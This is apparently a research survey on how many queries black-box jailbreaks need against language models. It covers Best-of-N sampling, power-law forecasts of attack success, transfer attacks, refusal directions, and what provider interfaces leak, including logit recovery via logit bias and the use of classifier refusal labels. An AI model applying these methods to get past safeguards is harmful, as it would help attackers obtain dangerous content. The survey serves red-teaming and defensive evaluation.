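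With a limit of 100 queries, He and colleagues found that PAIR succeeded on 78.5% of requests against GPT-4o, at about 37 queries per success, counting queries from failed attempts. Against gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, it succeeded on 30.5%, at about 258 queries per success. Best-of-N, which ignores what the replies say, succeeded less often than PAIR against GPT-4o (54.5%) but far more often against gpt-oss-120b (71.0%). He and colleagues note that the gpt-oss models refuse in very uniform language, and suggest that this hampers another attack that chooses its next strategy based on the target's replies. PAIR may have the same difficulty, since nearly identical refusals give the model that writes its prompts very little information.

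## Language model experiments with refusals only

An attacker who keeps getting the same refusal can keep trying and use the replies only to know when to stop. Any search that tries to learn from refusals has to do better than this blind repetition, which works more often than one might expect.

### Sampling until something works

Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, tested blind repetition on eight then-current models. They sent each of 159 harmful requests up to 10,000 times, randomly changing its text each time. A language model judged the replies, and people checked those it flagged.

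Within 10,000 tries, the attack succeeded on 89% of requests with GPT-4o, 78% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 50% with Gemini 1.5 Pro. Within 100 tries, it had already succeeded on 50% with GPT-4o and 41% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The 100-try run on GPT-4o cost $9. When Hughes and colleagues sent each request once without changes, 0.6% succeeded with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and none with Gemini 1.5 Pro.

Varying the prompt helped more than resampling the reply. With 500 tries per request, altered prompts had a success rate 3.5 to 22 times that of unaltered prompts, depending on the model. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 reduced the success rate by 0.7 to 27.7 percentage points.

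Prompts that had worked once succeeded about 30% of the time on average when Hughes and colleagues sent them again. The researchers also showed models a list of altered prompts that had worked and a list of ones that had failed, and the models could not identify a difference. If there is no pattern, a record of past failures can't help an attacker choose the next prompt.

A better starting point reduced the number of tries needed, with no change in feedback. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reaching a 74% success rate took 6,000 tries per request. Putting a prepared text in front of each request cut this to 274, even though that text alone worked on only 6.3% of requests.

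### Where the power law comes from

Hughes and colleagues found that the success rate on most models roughly followed a power law,

−ln(ASR) = *aN*^(−*b*),

where ASR is the attack success rate, *N* is the number of tries per request, and *a* and *b* are constants that depend on the model. A curve of this form through the two rates for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 41% and 78%, has *b* ≈ 0.28 and reaches 95% only after about 3 million tries.

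The success rate rises much more slowly than it would if every request had the same chance of success on each try. In that case, a 41% success rate after 100 tries would imply 99.5% after 1,000, because 0.59¹⁰, or about 0.5%, of requests would have failed every time.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explain the slow rise by differences between requests. A single request survives *N* tries with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*, which is close to e^(−*pN*) when *p* is small and so falls exponentially. Individual requests in the data from Hughes and colleagues followed this pattern. The average share of requests that survive is

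*S*(*N*) = ∫₀¹ (1 − *p*)^*N* *f*(*p*) d*p*,

where *f*(*p*) describes how common each value of *p* is. After many tries, nearly all the survivors have a *p* of about 1/*N* or less, so only the shape of *f* near zero matters. Suppose that *f*(*p*) is close to *Cp*^(*b*−1) there, for some constant *C*. Substituting *z* = *pN*, as *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) does for problem solving in general, gives

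*S*(*N*) ≈ *CN*^(−*b*) ∫₀^∞ e^(−*z*) *z*^(*b*−1) d*z*.

The integral no longer contains *N*, so *S* falls as *N*^(−*b*). Once *S* is small, it nearly equals −ln(ASR), which gives the law Hughes and colleagues observed. Schaeffer and colleagues also proved the converse under mild assumptions, that a power law can arise only if *f* has this shape near zero. *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) had already derived such a law by assuming a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1.

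Suppose that half of all requests have a *p* of 0.1, a quarter have 0.01, an eighth have 0.001, and so on, with each group half as large as the one before and having a tenth of its *p*. Making ten times as many tries then halves the share of requests still unbroken, which corresponds to *b* ≈ 0.3. Now suppose instead that the hardest eighth of requests, those with a *p* of 0.0001 or less, are impossible, with *p* = 0.

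| Tries per request | Still unbroken if every request can break | Still unbroken if the hardest eighth can't |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64.9% | 64.9% |
| 100 | 32.9% | 33.0% |
| 1,000 | 16.5% | 17.1% |
| 10,000 | 8.2% | 12.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 2.1% | 12.5% |

Testing each request 100 times would be too few tries to distinguish these two cases. Even after 1,000 tries, they would differ by about one request out of 159. Extending the early trend to a million tries would give a prediction that 2.1% of requests remain unbroken, when the true figure might be 12.5%.

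A forecast can also be too low, as it was for Llama 3 8B, where the success rate rose faster than any power law. Schaeffer and colleagues found that every request succeeded against that model within the budget, so the test set lacked the very hard requests that slow the rise in the average success rate.

Errors in judging replies can make impossible requests look possible. If a judge wrongly passes one reply in 1,000, a request with *p* = 0 will seem to succeed after about 1,000 tries on average. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 unaltered requests to Llama 2 7B 100 times each, at an ordinary temperature of 0.8. In their tests with one reply per request, no unaltered request had succeeded against this model. With 100 replies per request, a judge that only looked for refusal phrases counted at least one success for every request, while a language model that assessed the content did so for 50%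 of them.

Checking by hand removes false successes but can make some requests look unbreakable when they are not. In the tests by Hughes and colleagues, a run could stop when the automated judge flagged a reply. If people later rejected that reply, the request counted as unbroken, even though more tries might have succeeded. Hughes and colleagues say this is why success levelled off on Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.

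### Forecasts from small samples

Developers want to know how well a model will resist more tries than they can test. Hughes and colleagues fitted their power law to the first 1,000 tries and used it to predict the final success rate, after 10,000 tries for text and 7,200 for images and audio. The predictions were off by 4.6 percentage points on average and were consistently too low for the models that turned out easiest to break.

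Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, describe statistical problems with fitting a line to a success curve. The points on the curve come from the same tries, so they aren't independent, and the early part of a curve may not follow the law that holds at larger *N*. With small samples, straight-line fits on logarithmic scales often predicted success rates above 100%. Kazdan and colleagues instead estimate how *p* varies between requests by fitting a Beta distribution to the number of successes on each one. They also use more of the tries on the hardest requests, because those determine the success rate at large *N*. Their predictions were closer to the results of 10,000 real tries per request, in tests that included the jailbreak data from Hughes and colleagues.

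A similar method did well on newer models. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used 100 tries per request to predict the success rate after 1,000. It tested three attacks on GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 3.1 8B, with two judges. The average error was 1.66 percentage points, and the largest was about 6. A simpler method, which takes each request's observed success rate as its true *p*, was off by 12.04 points on average. This method assumes that a request that fails all 100 tries can never succeed.

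Feng and colleagues also measured how many tries it took to break 95% of requests. For three combinations of attack, model and judge, it took 223, 320 and 484 tries, compared with predictions of 197, 382 and 466 based on 200 tries. The best attack for one try wasn't always the best for many. On the first try against GPT-4.1 mini, random changes to the text did worse than an attack that used a specially trained model, but they did better by the fifteenth.

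Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes the power law. On one small open model, the exponent *b*, which would stay constant under a power law, rose from 0.1 after 2 tries to more than 2 after several hundred. Biroli argues that very hard requests are rarer than a power law implies, so the share of requests still unbroken falls faster and faster as tries increase. For two models, Biroli's formula used data from the first 100 tries to predict the share still unbroken at up to 10,000 tries, and was typically off by a factor of about 1.2. The method of Feng and colleagues was off by a factor of 1.7 on one model and nearly 2 on the other. Most of Biroli's experiments added random noise to the model's internal representation of the prompt rather than to the text, so the results may not apply fully to attacks through an ordinary interface.

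All of these methods assume that every request can eventually succeed. With stricter judging, up to 43 of Biroli's 400 requests failed on all 10,000 tries. Seeing 10,000 failures in a row shows only that *p* is probably below about 0.0003, so it can't distinguish a very hard request from an impossible one. Kazdan and colleagues likewise note that their data can't measure a *p* below about 0.0001.

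Developers can learn about rare failures with fewer queries than attackers can. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested between 100 and 1,000 prompts that asked for dangerous chemical or biological information, and used the ten most effective to predict how likely the most effective of up to 90,000 prompts was to work. The predicted probability was within a factor of ten of the true one 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 prompts to make predictions for 90,000.

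Most of these tests used log-probabilities to find how likely the model was to write a particular harmful sentence. Jones and colleagues also estimated probabilities by sampling, as an attacker who sees only refusals would have to. Their forecasts remained accurate but required at least 100 replies to each of 10,000 prompts, or at least a million replies in total.

### Newer models

Results for more recent models also show that the chance of success varies widely between cases. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a test by the security firm Gray Swan of prompt injection rather than jailbreaks. Strong attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one try, 33.6% with 10 and 63% with 100. If every case had the same 4.7% chance on each try, the rates would have been 38% after 10 tries and 99% after 100.

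The success rate for one try is therefore a poor guide to the rate over many. In late 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* put the chance that one jailbreak attempt gets help with chemical weapons at 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. A rate of 1.4% could mean that attempts always succeed on about one case in 70 and never on the rest, or that they succeed about once in 70 tries on every case. After 100 tries per case, the success rate would be 1.4% in the first situation and 76% in the second. Few developers publish the figures that would distinguish the two. When VentureBeat compared four developers' reporting of prompt injection tests in 2026, only Anthropic gave success rates for several numbers of attempts.

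*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) gives some idea of how much replies from current models help an attacker. It compares TAP, the tree search that uses the target's replies to improve its prompts, with a persuasion attack that sends one prompt and uses no feedback. An attempt counted as successful if at least four of five judges called the result harmful.

| Target | Tree search with feedback | Single persuasive prompt |
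|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.52% | 3.00% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 5.02% | 0.42% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 8.75% | 7.63% |

The search's success rate was 12 times the single prompt's on Fable 5 but only slightly higher on Fable 5.1. These rates are shares of attempts, not of requests. The two attacks also use different kinds of prompts, so feedback may not explain the whole gap. Still, the difference between the models suggests that how much replies help depends heavily on the target.

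### Universal jailbreaks from one bit per query

An attacker can also use each yes-or-no reply to decide what to send next. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, February 2026) reported universal jailbreaks found this way against two deployed classifiers, Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and GPT-5's input classifier. The only feedback was whether the classifier flagged each query, and the search set off many flags.

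One attack took about 660,000 queries and cost $330, and the other took about 800,000 and cost $210. These costs, at most 0.05 cents per query, would stop few attackers. Both attacks used far more queries than most experiments with richer feedback, such as scores or comparisons.

| Study | Feedback | Target | Goal | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Comparisons | Claude Sonnet 4 | One request at a time | about 379 per success |
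| Sitawarin and colleagues | Log-probabilities | Llama 2 7B | One request at a time | about 37,800 per success |
| Feng and colleagues | Success or failure, used only to stop | Llama 3.1 8B | 95% of requests, each attacked separately | up to 484 per request |
| Hayase and colleagues | Filter scores | OpenAI's moderation service | One string for many texts | 64,000 or 1.3 million |
| Davies and colleagues | Flagged or not | Two deployed classifiers | Universal jailbreak | about 660,000 and 800,000 |

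The type of feedback doesn't explain these numbers by itself, since blind repetition took fewer queries than a search with log-probabilities. The strength of the target also makes a large difference. With the same kind of feedback, the comparison search of Zhang and colleagues took about 30 times as many queries per success on Claude Sonnet 4 as on Claude Sonnet 3.5. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that under identical test conditions, testers jailbroke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each, but did not jailbreak Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Davies and colleagues chose especially strong targets, of a kind that had withstood thousands of hours of human attacks.

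They also had a harder goal. When Hayase and colleagues attacked OpenAI's filter, finding one string that worked on nearly all texts took 200 times as many queries as finding a string for a single text, although the filter returned scores in both cases. The shortest universal string Hayase and colleagues found took more queries than either attack by Davies and colleagues.

However, an attacker has to find a universal jailbreak only once. If it is then used for 1,000 harmful requests, the 660,000 queries needed to find it average 660 per request. That is not far above the limit of 484 queries per request at which Feng and colleagues broke 95% of requests to Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker target, by blind repetition.

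The image experiments give only a rough idea of how many queries an attacker might have saved by seeing scores. In those experiments, hiding scores multiplied the number of queries by 15 to 230. If the same range applied here, an attack that took 660,000 queries without scores would take about 2,900 to 44,000 with them. To find the actual factor, researchers would have to attack the same classifier twice with the same goal, once with its score visible and once with only its verdict.

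## How well the optimization bounds fit prompts

Suppose an attacker adds 25 tokens to a request, as Andriushchenko and colleagues did, and the model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. There are 10¹²⁵ possible additions, and identifying one takes about 415 bits of information. The convex theorems require numerical inputs, and language models convert each token into a list of numbers. With 4,096 numbers per token, the addition has *d* = 25 × 4,096 = 102,400 dimensions.

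With that many dimensions, estimating one gradient by finite differences takes 102,401 exact scores. Even Dorn and colleagues' lower bound for the hardest function is 32,000 scores. Yet Zhang and colleagues' comparison search jailbroke Llama 3.1 70B in an average of 15 queries.

A particular problem can be much easier than the worst case, but 15 one-bit replies can't single out one string among 10¹²⁵. An attacker who tossed a coin instead of reading each reply would match all 15 real replies once in 32,768 runs, and the search would then end at the same jailbreak. The attacker's starting prompt and method must therefore have made success fairly likely before the first query. There are four possible explanations, and each contradicts a different assumption of the theorems.

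### Many prompts work

The theorems require a point within ε of the best possible value, but an attacker needs only a prompt that works, which requires less accuracy. Raising the success probability *p* from 0.0001 to ½ reduces −ln *p* from 9.21 to 0.69. If the best prompt always works, the relative accuracy *A* has to be at least about 27, which is very low by the standards of the theory. Even so, *d*√*A* is about 530,000, because the searcher has to learn about every dimension of a theorem's hardest functions.

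Prompts seem to be easier because so many of them work. *AmpleGCG* (Liao and Sun, 2024) ran the gradient attack GCG on 30 requests and tested every string it considered, instead of only the one with the best score. On Llama 2 7B, a run considered 256 strings at each of 1,000 steps. For each request the attack broke, an average of 12,321 different strings worked, or roughly 5% of those considered. On Vicuna 7B, with half as many steps, an average of 46,205 worked, or 36%. These strings came from a gradient search, and random strings would probably work far less often.

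Rajput and Subramanyam (2026), in *SALSA*, trained a small generator on 1,686 strings that had worked on three open models, then drew new strings from it to attack Llama 2 13B. The attack used the model's replies only to check for success. The last column below shows the results we would see if every draw had an independent 5% chance of success on every request.

| Strings drawn per request | Measured success rate | With a constant 5% chance |
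|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 15 | 48% | 54% |
| 25 | 73% | 72% |
| 50 | 84% | 92% |
| 100 | 96% | 99% |

The two columns are close, so this attack behaves much like repeated guessing with a 5% chance of success. At that rate, the number of possible strings has little effect on how many queries the attack needs.

Vega, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Monkeys at Play*, used an even cruder method, trying 25 randomly altered versions of each request, for example with 5% of the characters changed. The largest increases in success rate were 11 to 21 percentage points across the safety-trained Llama 3, Phi 3 and Qwen 2 models. The models used greedy decoding, so the gain came from the altered prompts and not from resampling replies.

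One string can also work on several requests. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) examined 1,200 strings, each of which GCG had found while attacking Gemma 2 2B on a single request. Most worked on at least 2% of 741 harmful requests.

### A prepared start

The theorems assume that the searcher knows nothing about the function except how smooth it is and roughly how far away the minimum lies. A hand-written jailbreak template breaks this assumption because it contains what its author learned from earlier models. Andriushchenko and colleagues, for example, adjusted the rules in their template one at a time on GPT-3.5 Turbo.

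In the convex theory, a better start helps only by shortening the distance *R* to the minimum, and the number of queries is proportional to *R*. Getting from 530,000 queries to 15 would require a start about 35,000 times closer, and a start that close would already count as a success. But the template that Zhang and colleagues used on Llama 3.1 70B failed on every request before the search began. A good template therefore seems to put the search where many small changes lead to success, an effect the theory doesn't describe.

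Results with worse starting prompts are mixed. Starting from a random string barely slowed the search by Zhang and colleagues on Llama 3.1 70B, while Hayase and colleagues nearly always failed when they started from random tokens. But Hayase and colleagues wanted the model to produce an exact sentence, and far fewer prompts can do that than can produce some harmful answer. How much a good start helps probably depends on how common successful prompts are.

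### Attacks borrowed from other models

An attacker can also prepare an attack on one model and use it on another, which is called transfer. This breaks the assumption that every query goes to an unknown target. If the attacker's best guess already works 90% of the time, Głuch and Urbanke's lower bound is close to zero.

Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of transfer on their image task. They altered the photographs to fool three versions of CLIP, a public model that matches pictures with text, and then tested the altered photographs on other models. They also used them as starting points for their comparison search.

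| Target | Comparisons alone | Transfer alone | Transfer, then comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 50.8% | 92.9% | 94.7% |
| GPT-5 mini | 35.1% | 71.9% | 80.7% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 28.1% | 63.2% | 70.2% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 45.6% | 35.1% | 59.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 14.0% | 49.1% | 56.1% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 26.3% | 31.6% | 64.9% |

Zhang and colleagues tested ten models, and transfer alone did better than the comparison search on all of them except Claude Haiku 3.5. They suggest that OpenAI's models process images in much the same way as CLIP. On Claude Opus 4, the comparison search succeeded about half the time when it started from failed transfers, but only 26.3% of the time when it started from the original photographs.

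Text attacks transfer less predictably. Strings from Rajput and Subramanyam's generator jailbroke GPT-3.5 Turbo on 99% of requests within 100 draws, but GPT-4o on only 45%. A rival generator trained on strings from Llama 2 alone reached 1% on GPT-4o, and adding strings from two more models to its training data raised this to 22%. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (Ball, Hasrati and colleagues, 2025) found that strings made for Llama 3.2 1B often worked on Qwen 2.5 3B, while strings made for Qwen rarely worked on Llama. Llama was harder to jailbreak, so strings developed on a well-defended model may transfer better.

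Similarity between models also helps predict whether a jailbreak transfers. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) tested 10,329 jailbreak prompts on 20 open-weight models. They called two models similar if both tended to place the same harmless prompts close together in their internal representations. Strong jailbreaks transferred well between all the most similar models, and also between some dissimilar ones.

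They then made models more similar by training one open model on another's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. In all three pairs they tried, jailbreaks built on the trained copy transferred better to the original. An attacker who copied a commercial model this way would send more queries than the lower bound of 32,000, but none of them would ask for anything harmful. The attacker could also reuse the copy for every later attack.

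Capable open-weight models weaken the protection a developer gets from hiding scores. An attacker can run millions of trials on an open model and send the target only the best candidates. How well this works depends on how closely the two models resemble each other. The distillation tests used open models with at most 27 billion parameters as targets, so they don't show how well the method works on the strongest commercial models.

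Angell and colleagues recommend separate safety classifiers because developers can update them independently of the model. If nobody outside the company has a similar classifier, attackers have no good substitute to practise on. This may be one reason Davies and colleagues needed more than 600,000 queries against each of the two classifiers they attacked.

### Few directions inside the model

A model's refusals might also depend on only a few internal quantities. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) subtracted a model's average internal state on harmless requests from its average on harmful ones to get a direction in the space of internal states. Removing this direction made chat models answer many harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones, so the paper describes the direction as both necessary and sufficient for refusal.

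Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) later found several independent directions that control refusal, as well as cones in which every direction does, in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*. Removing any one of these directions can be enough to make a model answer, so having more of them doesn't necessarily make the model harder to attack and may give an attacker more options.

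*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of unsafe requests and of requests with missing information. Each kind had its own direction in the model's activations, but strengthening any of these directions made the model refuse more requests of every kind, at nearly the same rate. The choice of direction mainly changed the style of the refusal.

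If refusal depended on five numbers that an attacker could adjust directly, *d* would be 5 and *d*√*A* about 26, which is close to the lowest published query counts. The convex lower bounds would no longer apply, because the hard functions behind them depend on all *d* numbers. But an attacker who sends text can only adjust a model's internal state indirectly, by finding words that move it the right way.

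Low-dimensional refusal may matter more because it makes successful strings common. Suppose each random string shifts one internal number by a normally distributed amount, and the model answers if the shift exceeds three standard deviations. About one string in 740 would then work, whether there were a million possible strings or 10¹²⁵.

Ball and colleagues tested this idea with 10,000 strings for each of four small models. The further a string pushed the model's state away from the refusal direction, the more often it worked on other requests. Together, the size of that push, the request's own position along the direction and the size of any sideways shift explained 19% to 69% of the variation in success, depending on the model. When they changed GCG to favour a larger push, the share of successful string–request pairs on Llama 3.2 rose from 1.4% to at most 2.1%. The refusal direction is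 therefore part of the explanation, but a string that pushes a model away from it can still fail.

### Rough landscapes and whole tokens

Each assumption discussed so far fails in a way that makes the attacker's search easier than the theorems predict. Two others, convexity and the freedom to take tiny steps, also fail, which can make the search harder.

In a convex problem every local minimum is a global one, but a search over strings can get stuck at a string that no single-token change improves, even though much better strings exist. Confirming that no such change helps takes about 2.5 million scores, because each of the 25 tokens has 99,999 possible replacements. If improving the string requires changing two tokens at once, there are about 3 trillion combinations to try.

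*Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024) used GCG to make models write the word "purple" after they had been trained never to write it. The search often had little chance of success with standard settings, and the study reports that it sometimes needed longer strings, more steps or a hand-written start.

No theorem for convex functions limits how many queries a search over prompts can take. If only one string works and the scores of the others give no clue to it, finding it takes about 5 × 10¹²⁴ tries on average, even with exact scores. Richtárik and Mahran's method doesn't help, because it must be able to query any point in a continuous space, and a text interface accepts only whole tokens. Attackers therefore can't rely on the convex upper bounds for prompts, nor defenders on the lower bounds.

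Having to change whole tokens can also help an attacker. The high query counts for learning from refusals apply to small improvements, but changing one word might raise *p* from 0.0001 to 0.01. An attacker who tries the new prompt 299 times then has a 95% chance of at least one success, compared with 3% for the old prompt. Detecting a 50% improvement takes far more tries, about 1.1 million per prompt.

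### Do the ratios hold up better?

The theory may still predict how many more queries one kind of feedback requires than another, even if it gets the total number wrong. On smooth convex functions, optimizing with exact comparisons takes only slightly more queries than with exact scores. The image results of Zhang and colleagues seem to contradict this. On the six models that returned log-probabilities, the success rate was on average 39 percentage points higher with log-probabilities than with comparisons.

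The gap shrank to 16 points when both searches started from transferred images. A good starting point therefore makes the type of feedback less important, which the convex formulas don't predict. Much of the original gap came from the models' mistakes in comparing pictures, so these experiments can't show whether the formulas' prediction holds for exact comparisons.

The prediction that refusal-only feedback requires far more queries when *p* is small has a firmer basis, because it follows from counting random successes and doesn't depend on convexity, smoothness or the number of dimensions. It applies whenever an attacker has to rank two prompts by their refusals. But an attacker can avoid the extra queries by repeating one prompt, looking for large jumps or reusing an attack from another model. The prediction is therefore reliable for ranking similar prompts but much less reliable for jailbreaking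 as a whole.

### An experiment that would settle it

A fair test would use the same model, goal, starting prompts and query limit throughout, and change only the feedback.

| What the search receives | What it would measure |
|---|---|
| The exact log-probability of success | The baseline |
| An exact comparison, computed from two log-probabilities | The cost of hiding the size of a difference |
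| The model's own comparison | The added cost of its mistakes |
| Success or failure on one sampled reply | The cost of having only refusals to go on |
| Random numbers | How much progress comes from luck |

The Purple Problem suggests a convenient goal. Researchers could train an open model to avoid a harmless word and count an attack as successful if the reply begins with that word. If the word is a single token, its log-probability is exactly log *p*, so a higher score always means a higher chance of success, and no judge is needed. They could also simulate refusals by drawing each outcome at random with success probability *p*, so a million tries would take almost no compute.

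Experiments comparing these kinds of feedback would need to run more than one search method. A search that only keeps improvements, as Square Attack does, would perform identically with scores and with exact comparisons. The experiments should therefore also test each kind of feedback with the best method available for it, tuned on separate tasks. They should count each failed run as using the full query limit.

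Varying the starting conditions would then test the explanations separately:

- **Length of the added string.** If the convex bounds describe prompts, going from 5 tokens to 100 should multiply the number of score queries by about 20. If only a few internal directions matter, or successes are common, the number should change much less.
- **Starting success probability.** Lowering *p* from 0.1 to 0.0001 should make it about a thousand times as expensive to rank prompts by refusals. If the whole search becomes much less than a thousand times as expensive, large jumps or lucky successes must be making up the difference.
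- **Source of the starting prompt.** Comparing random strings, hand-written templates and strings from another model would show how many queries prior knowledge saves under each kind of feedback.

Repeating the test with real harmful requests would show how much an imperfect score and an imperfect judge change the results.

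## What deployed systems reveal and what red teams have needed

An experiment can vary only the feedback, but an attacker on a commercial service gets only what the provider chooses to return. As of late 2026, several of the newest models return no log-probabilities, but their interfaces give quite detailed information about blocked requests.

### Scores, reasoning and moderation

The reference page for OpenAI's main developer interface, *Create a model response*, still lists an option to return log-probabilities for up to 20 tokens at each position. Whether a caller gets them depends on the model and whether it reasons before answering. In the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a developer quotes the error that GPT-5 models return: "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models." In another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a developer reports getting log-probabilities from those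 two models with reasoning turned off.

According to OpenAI's *Changelog* for September 3, 2026, GPT-6 Astra offers no log-probabilities or custom temperature, and callers cannot turn off its reasoning. The entry for GPT-6.2 Astra, dated November 17, doesn't mention log-probabilities.

Google added log-probabilities to Gemini and then withdrew them from newer models. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced them in July 2025 for Gemini models on Vertex AI, Google's cloud service. Developers later reported in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* that requests to Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro had suddenly begun to fail. J_Kvt, who could still get log-probabilities from the older Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models* whether this was a bug. A reply on Google's forum said that it was intended and that 3.X models no longer return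 log-probabilities. The reply doesn't cover Gemini 4.

Anthropic's interface gives an attacker no such scores either. The sample responses in Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* have no field for log-probabilities.

All three companies also hide the full reasoning of their models. OpenAI offers a summary and an encrypted copy, which a caller cannot read but can send back to continue a conversation. Google's *Gemini の思考* ("Gemini Thinking") describes a similar arrangement that always includes an encrypted signature and sometimes a summary. Anthropic provides summaries on request and blocks prompts that try to make the model copy its reasoning into the answer. An attacker may still learn from a summary which part of a request caused the refusal.

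OpenAI and Google also report how many tokens the model used for reasoning. If a model uses more reasoning tokens on a borderline prompt than on an obviously forbidden one, this count is a crude score. It is unclear how closely the count follows a prompt's chance of success.

Moderation services provide more obvious scores. OpenAI can score both the prompt and the answer for several categories of harm. Google's *GenerateContentResponse* lists numerical scores for the probability and severity of harm. Hayase and colleagues used such scores to get texts past OpenAI's moderation filter. But a general moderation model is probably not the classifier that blocks help with biological weapons, so a better moderation score may not bring an attacker closer to a jailbreak.

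Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware can read every logit and all the reasoning. Companies that host such models may hide some of this. In 2025, DeepSeek showed the full reasoning of its R1 model but rejected requests for log-probabilities, although anyone could download R1 and compute them.

| Provider | Log-probabilities | Reasoning | What a blocked request can show |
|---|---|---|---|
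| OpenAI | Not for GPT-6 Astra | Summary | An error code, a delay or a notice |
| Google | Not for Gemini 3.X | Summary | A reason, harm scores, and whether the filter stopped the prompt or the answer |
| Anthropic | None | Summary | The policy area, how far the answer got, and any switch to another model |
| Open-weight model on own hardware | All | In full | Only the model's own refusal |

### Rebuilding hidden scores

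An attacker can sometimes recover scores that an interface hides. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, found ways to reconstruct logits that the interface did not display. They wanted to copy the weights of the model's last layer, but a jailbreak search can use the same logits.

Carlini and colleagues relied on the logit bias setting, which lets a caller add a chosen amount to a token's logit before softmax. At the time, OpenAI allowed biases of up to 100 in either direction, for up to 300 tokens at a time, and its interface listed the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens. A large bias pushed rare tokens onto that list, and the attacker could subtract the bias to get the original values. One query recovered four logits. For less than $20, they recovered the whole last layer of two small OpenAI models, up to a transformation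 that cannot be determined from the outputs.

Listing only the top token's log-probability would not have prevented this. Token probabilities add up to 1, so making a hidden token less likely makes the visible one more likely, by an amount that depends on the hidden probability. This method works poorly for very unlikely tokens. For prompt A, where the token that marks success has a probability of 0.0001, reducing its logit by 1 would change the visible log-probability by only 0.00006. Hayase and colleagues measured noise about a thousand times larger, though for a whole sentence.

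Carlini and colleagues could recover logits even from an interface that showed only the chosen token, without log-probabilities. At a temperature of 0, the model picks the token with the highest logit. If a token wins with a bias of 9.3 added to its logit but not with 9.1, its original logit is between 9.1 and 9.3 below the top one. Repeatedly halving this range finds the gap to any desired precision. The search needs a known success to start from, and a large enough bias provides one.

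The gap is about 9.21 for prompt A and 8.80 for prompt B. Starting from a range of 100, ten queries per prompt would measure each gap to within 0.1, which is enough to rank the prompts, while counting refusals takes about 1.1 million tries per prompt. As before, the comparison assumes that one token reliably marks success. It also assumes that the model always gives the same reply to the same query.

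To recover a complete set of logits, Carlini and colleagues adjusted many tokens at once. Their best method without log-probabilities took 3.7 queries per logit and gave 18 bits of precision. They also calculated how much any other method could improve on this. Suppose that each logit is equally likely to lie anywhere in a range of width *B*, independently of the others, and the attacker wants to know it to within ε. Each logit then contains log₂(*B*/ε) bits of information. If a query can adjust *N* tokens, the reply reveals at most about log₂ *N* bits, so the number of queries per logit is at least

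log₂(*B*/ε) / log₂ *N* ≈ 0.81 + 0.12 log₂(1/ε)

for *B* = 100 and *N* = 300. This gives 1.53 queries for 6 bits of precision and 3.57 for 23 bits. For the 18 bits that their method achieved, the minimum is about 3.0.

The lower bound shows that recovering the logits takes more queries when log-probabilities are hidden, but the attack shows that it is still feasible. The best method took 0.25 queries per logit with log-probabilities and about 15 times as many without them. The bound assumes that logits are evenly spread and independent, which Carlini and colleagues call unrealistic. If most logits cluster in a narrow range, an attacker could need fewer queries than the bound.

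This calculation applies only if the caller can set a logit bias. Carlini and colleagues, who reported the attack, suggested that providers forbid requests that use both logit bias and log-probabilities. After their report, OpenAI stopped the bias from affecting the log-probabilities it listed, and Google also changed its interface. OpenAI's current reference page for its main interface lists no logit-bias setting.

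Other settings could leak the same information. Carlini and colleagues warned that an adjustable temperature might reveal logits over many queries. GPT-6 Astra doesn't let users adjust the temperature, though OpenAI gives no reason for this in its changelog.

### What a blocked answer gives away

When Anthropic introduced classifiers that could interrupt its Claude 4 models, it marked blocked answers with the word "refusal" and gave no explanation. It now also names one of five policy areas: cybersecurity, biology, the development of competing AI models, attempts to extract the model's reasoning, and general harms. The category gives attackers little information, because they know what they asked for. The "refusal" label is more useful to them. The model's own refusals appear as ordinary text, so the label shows that a classifier stopped the request.

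An attacker who can tell the classifier's refusals from the model's own can work on getting past each separately. If each guess has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting past the classifier and the same chance of getting past the model's training, this cuts the average from about a million queries to about 2,000, as in the earlier example of two separate choices.

Google's interface also reports blocked prompts separately from interrupted answers. One of its codes means the filter recognized the prompt as a jailbreak attempt.

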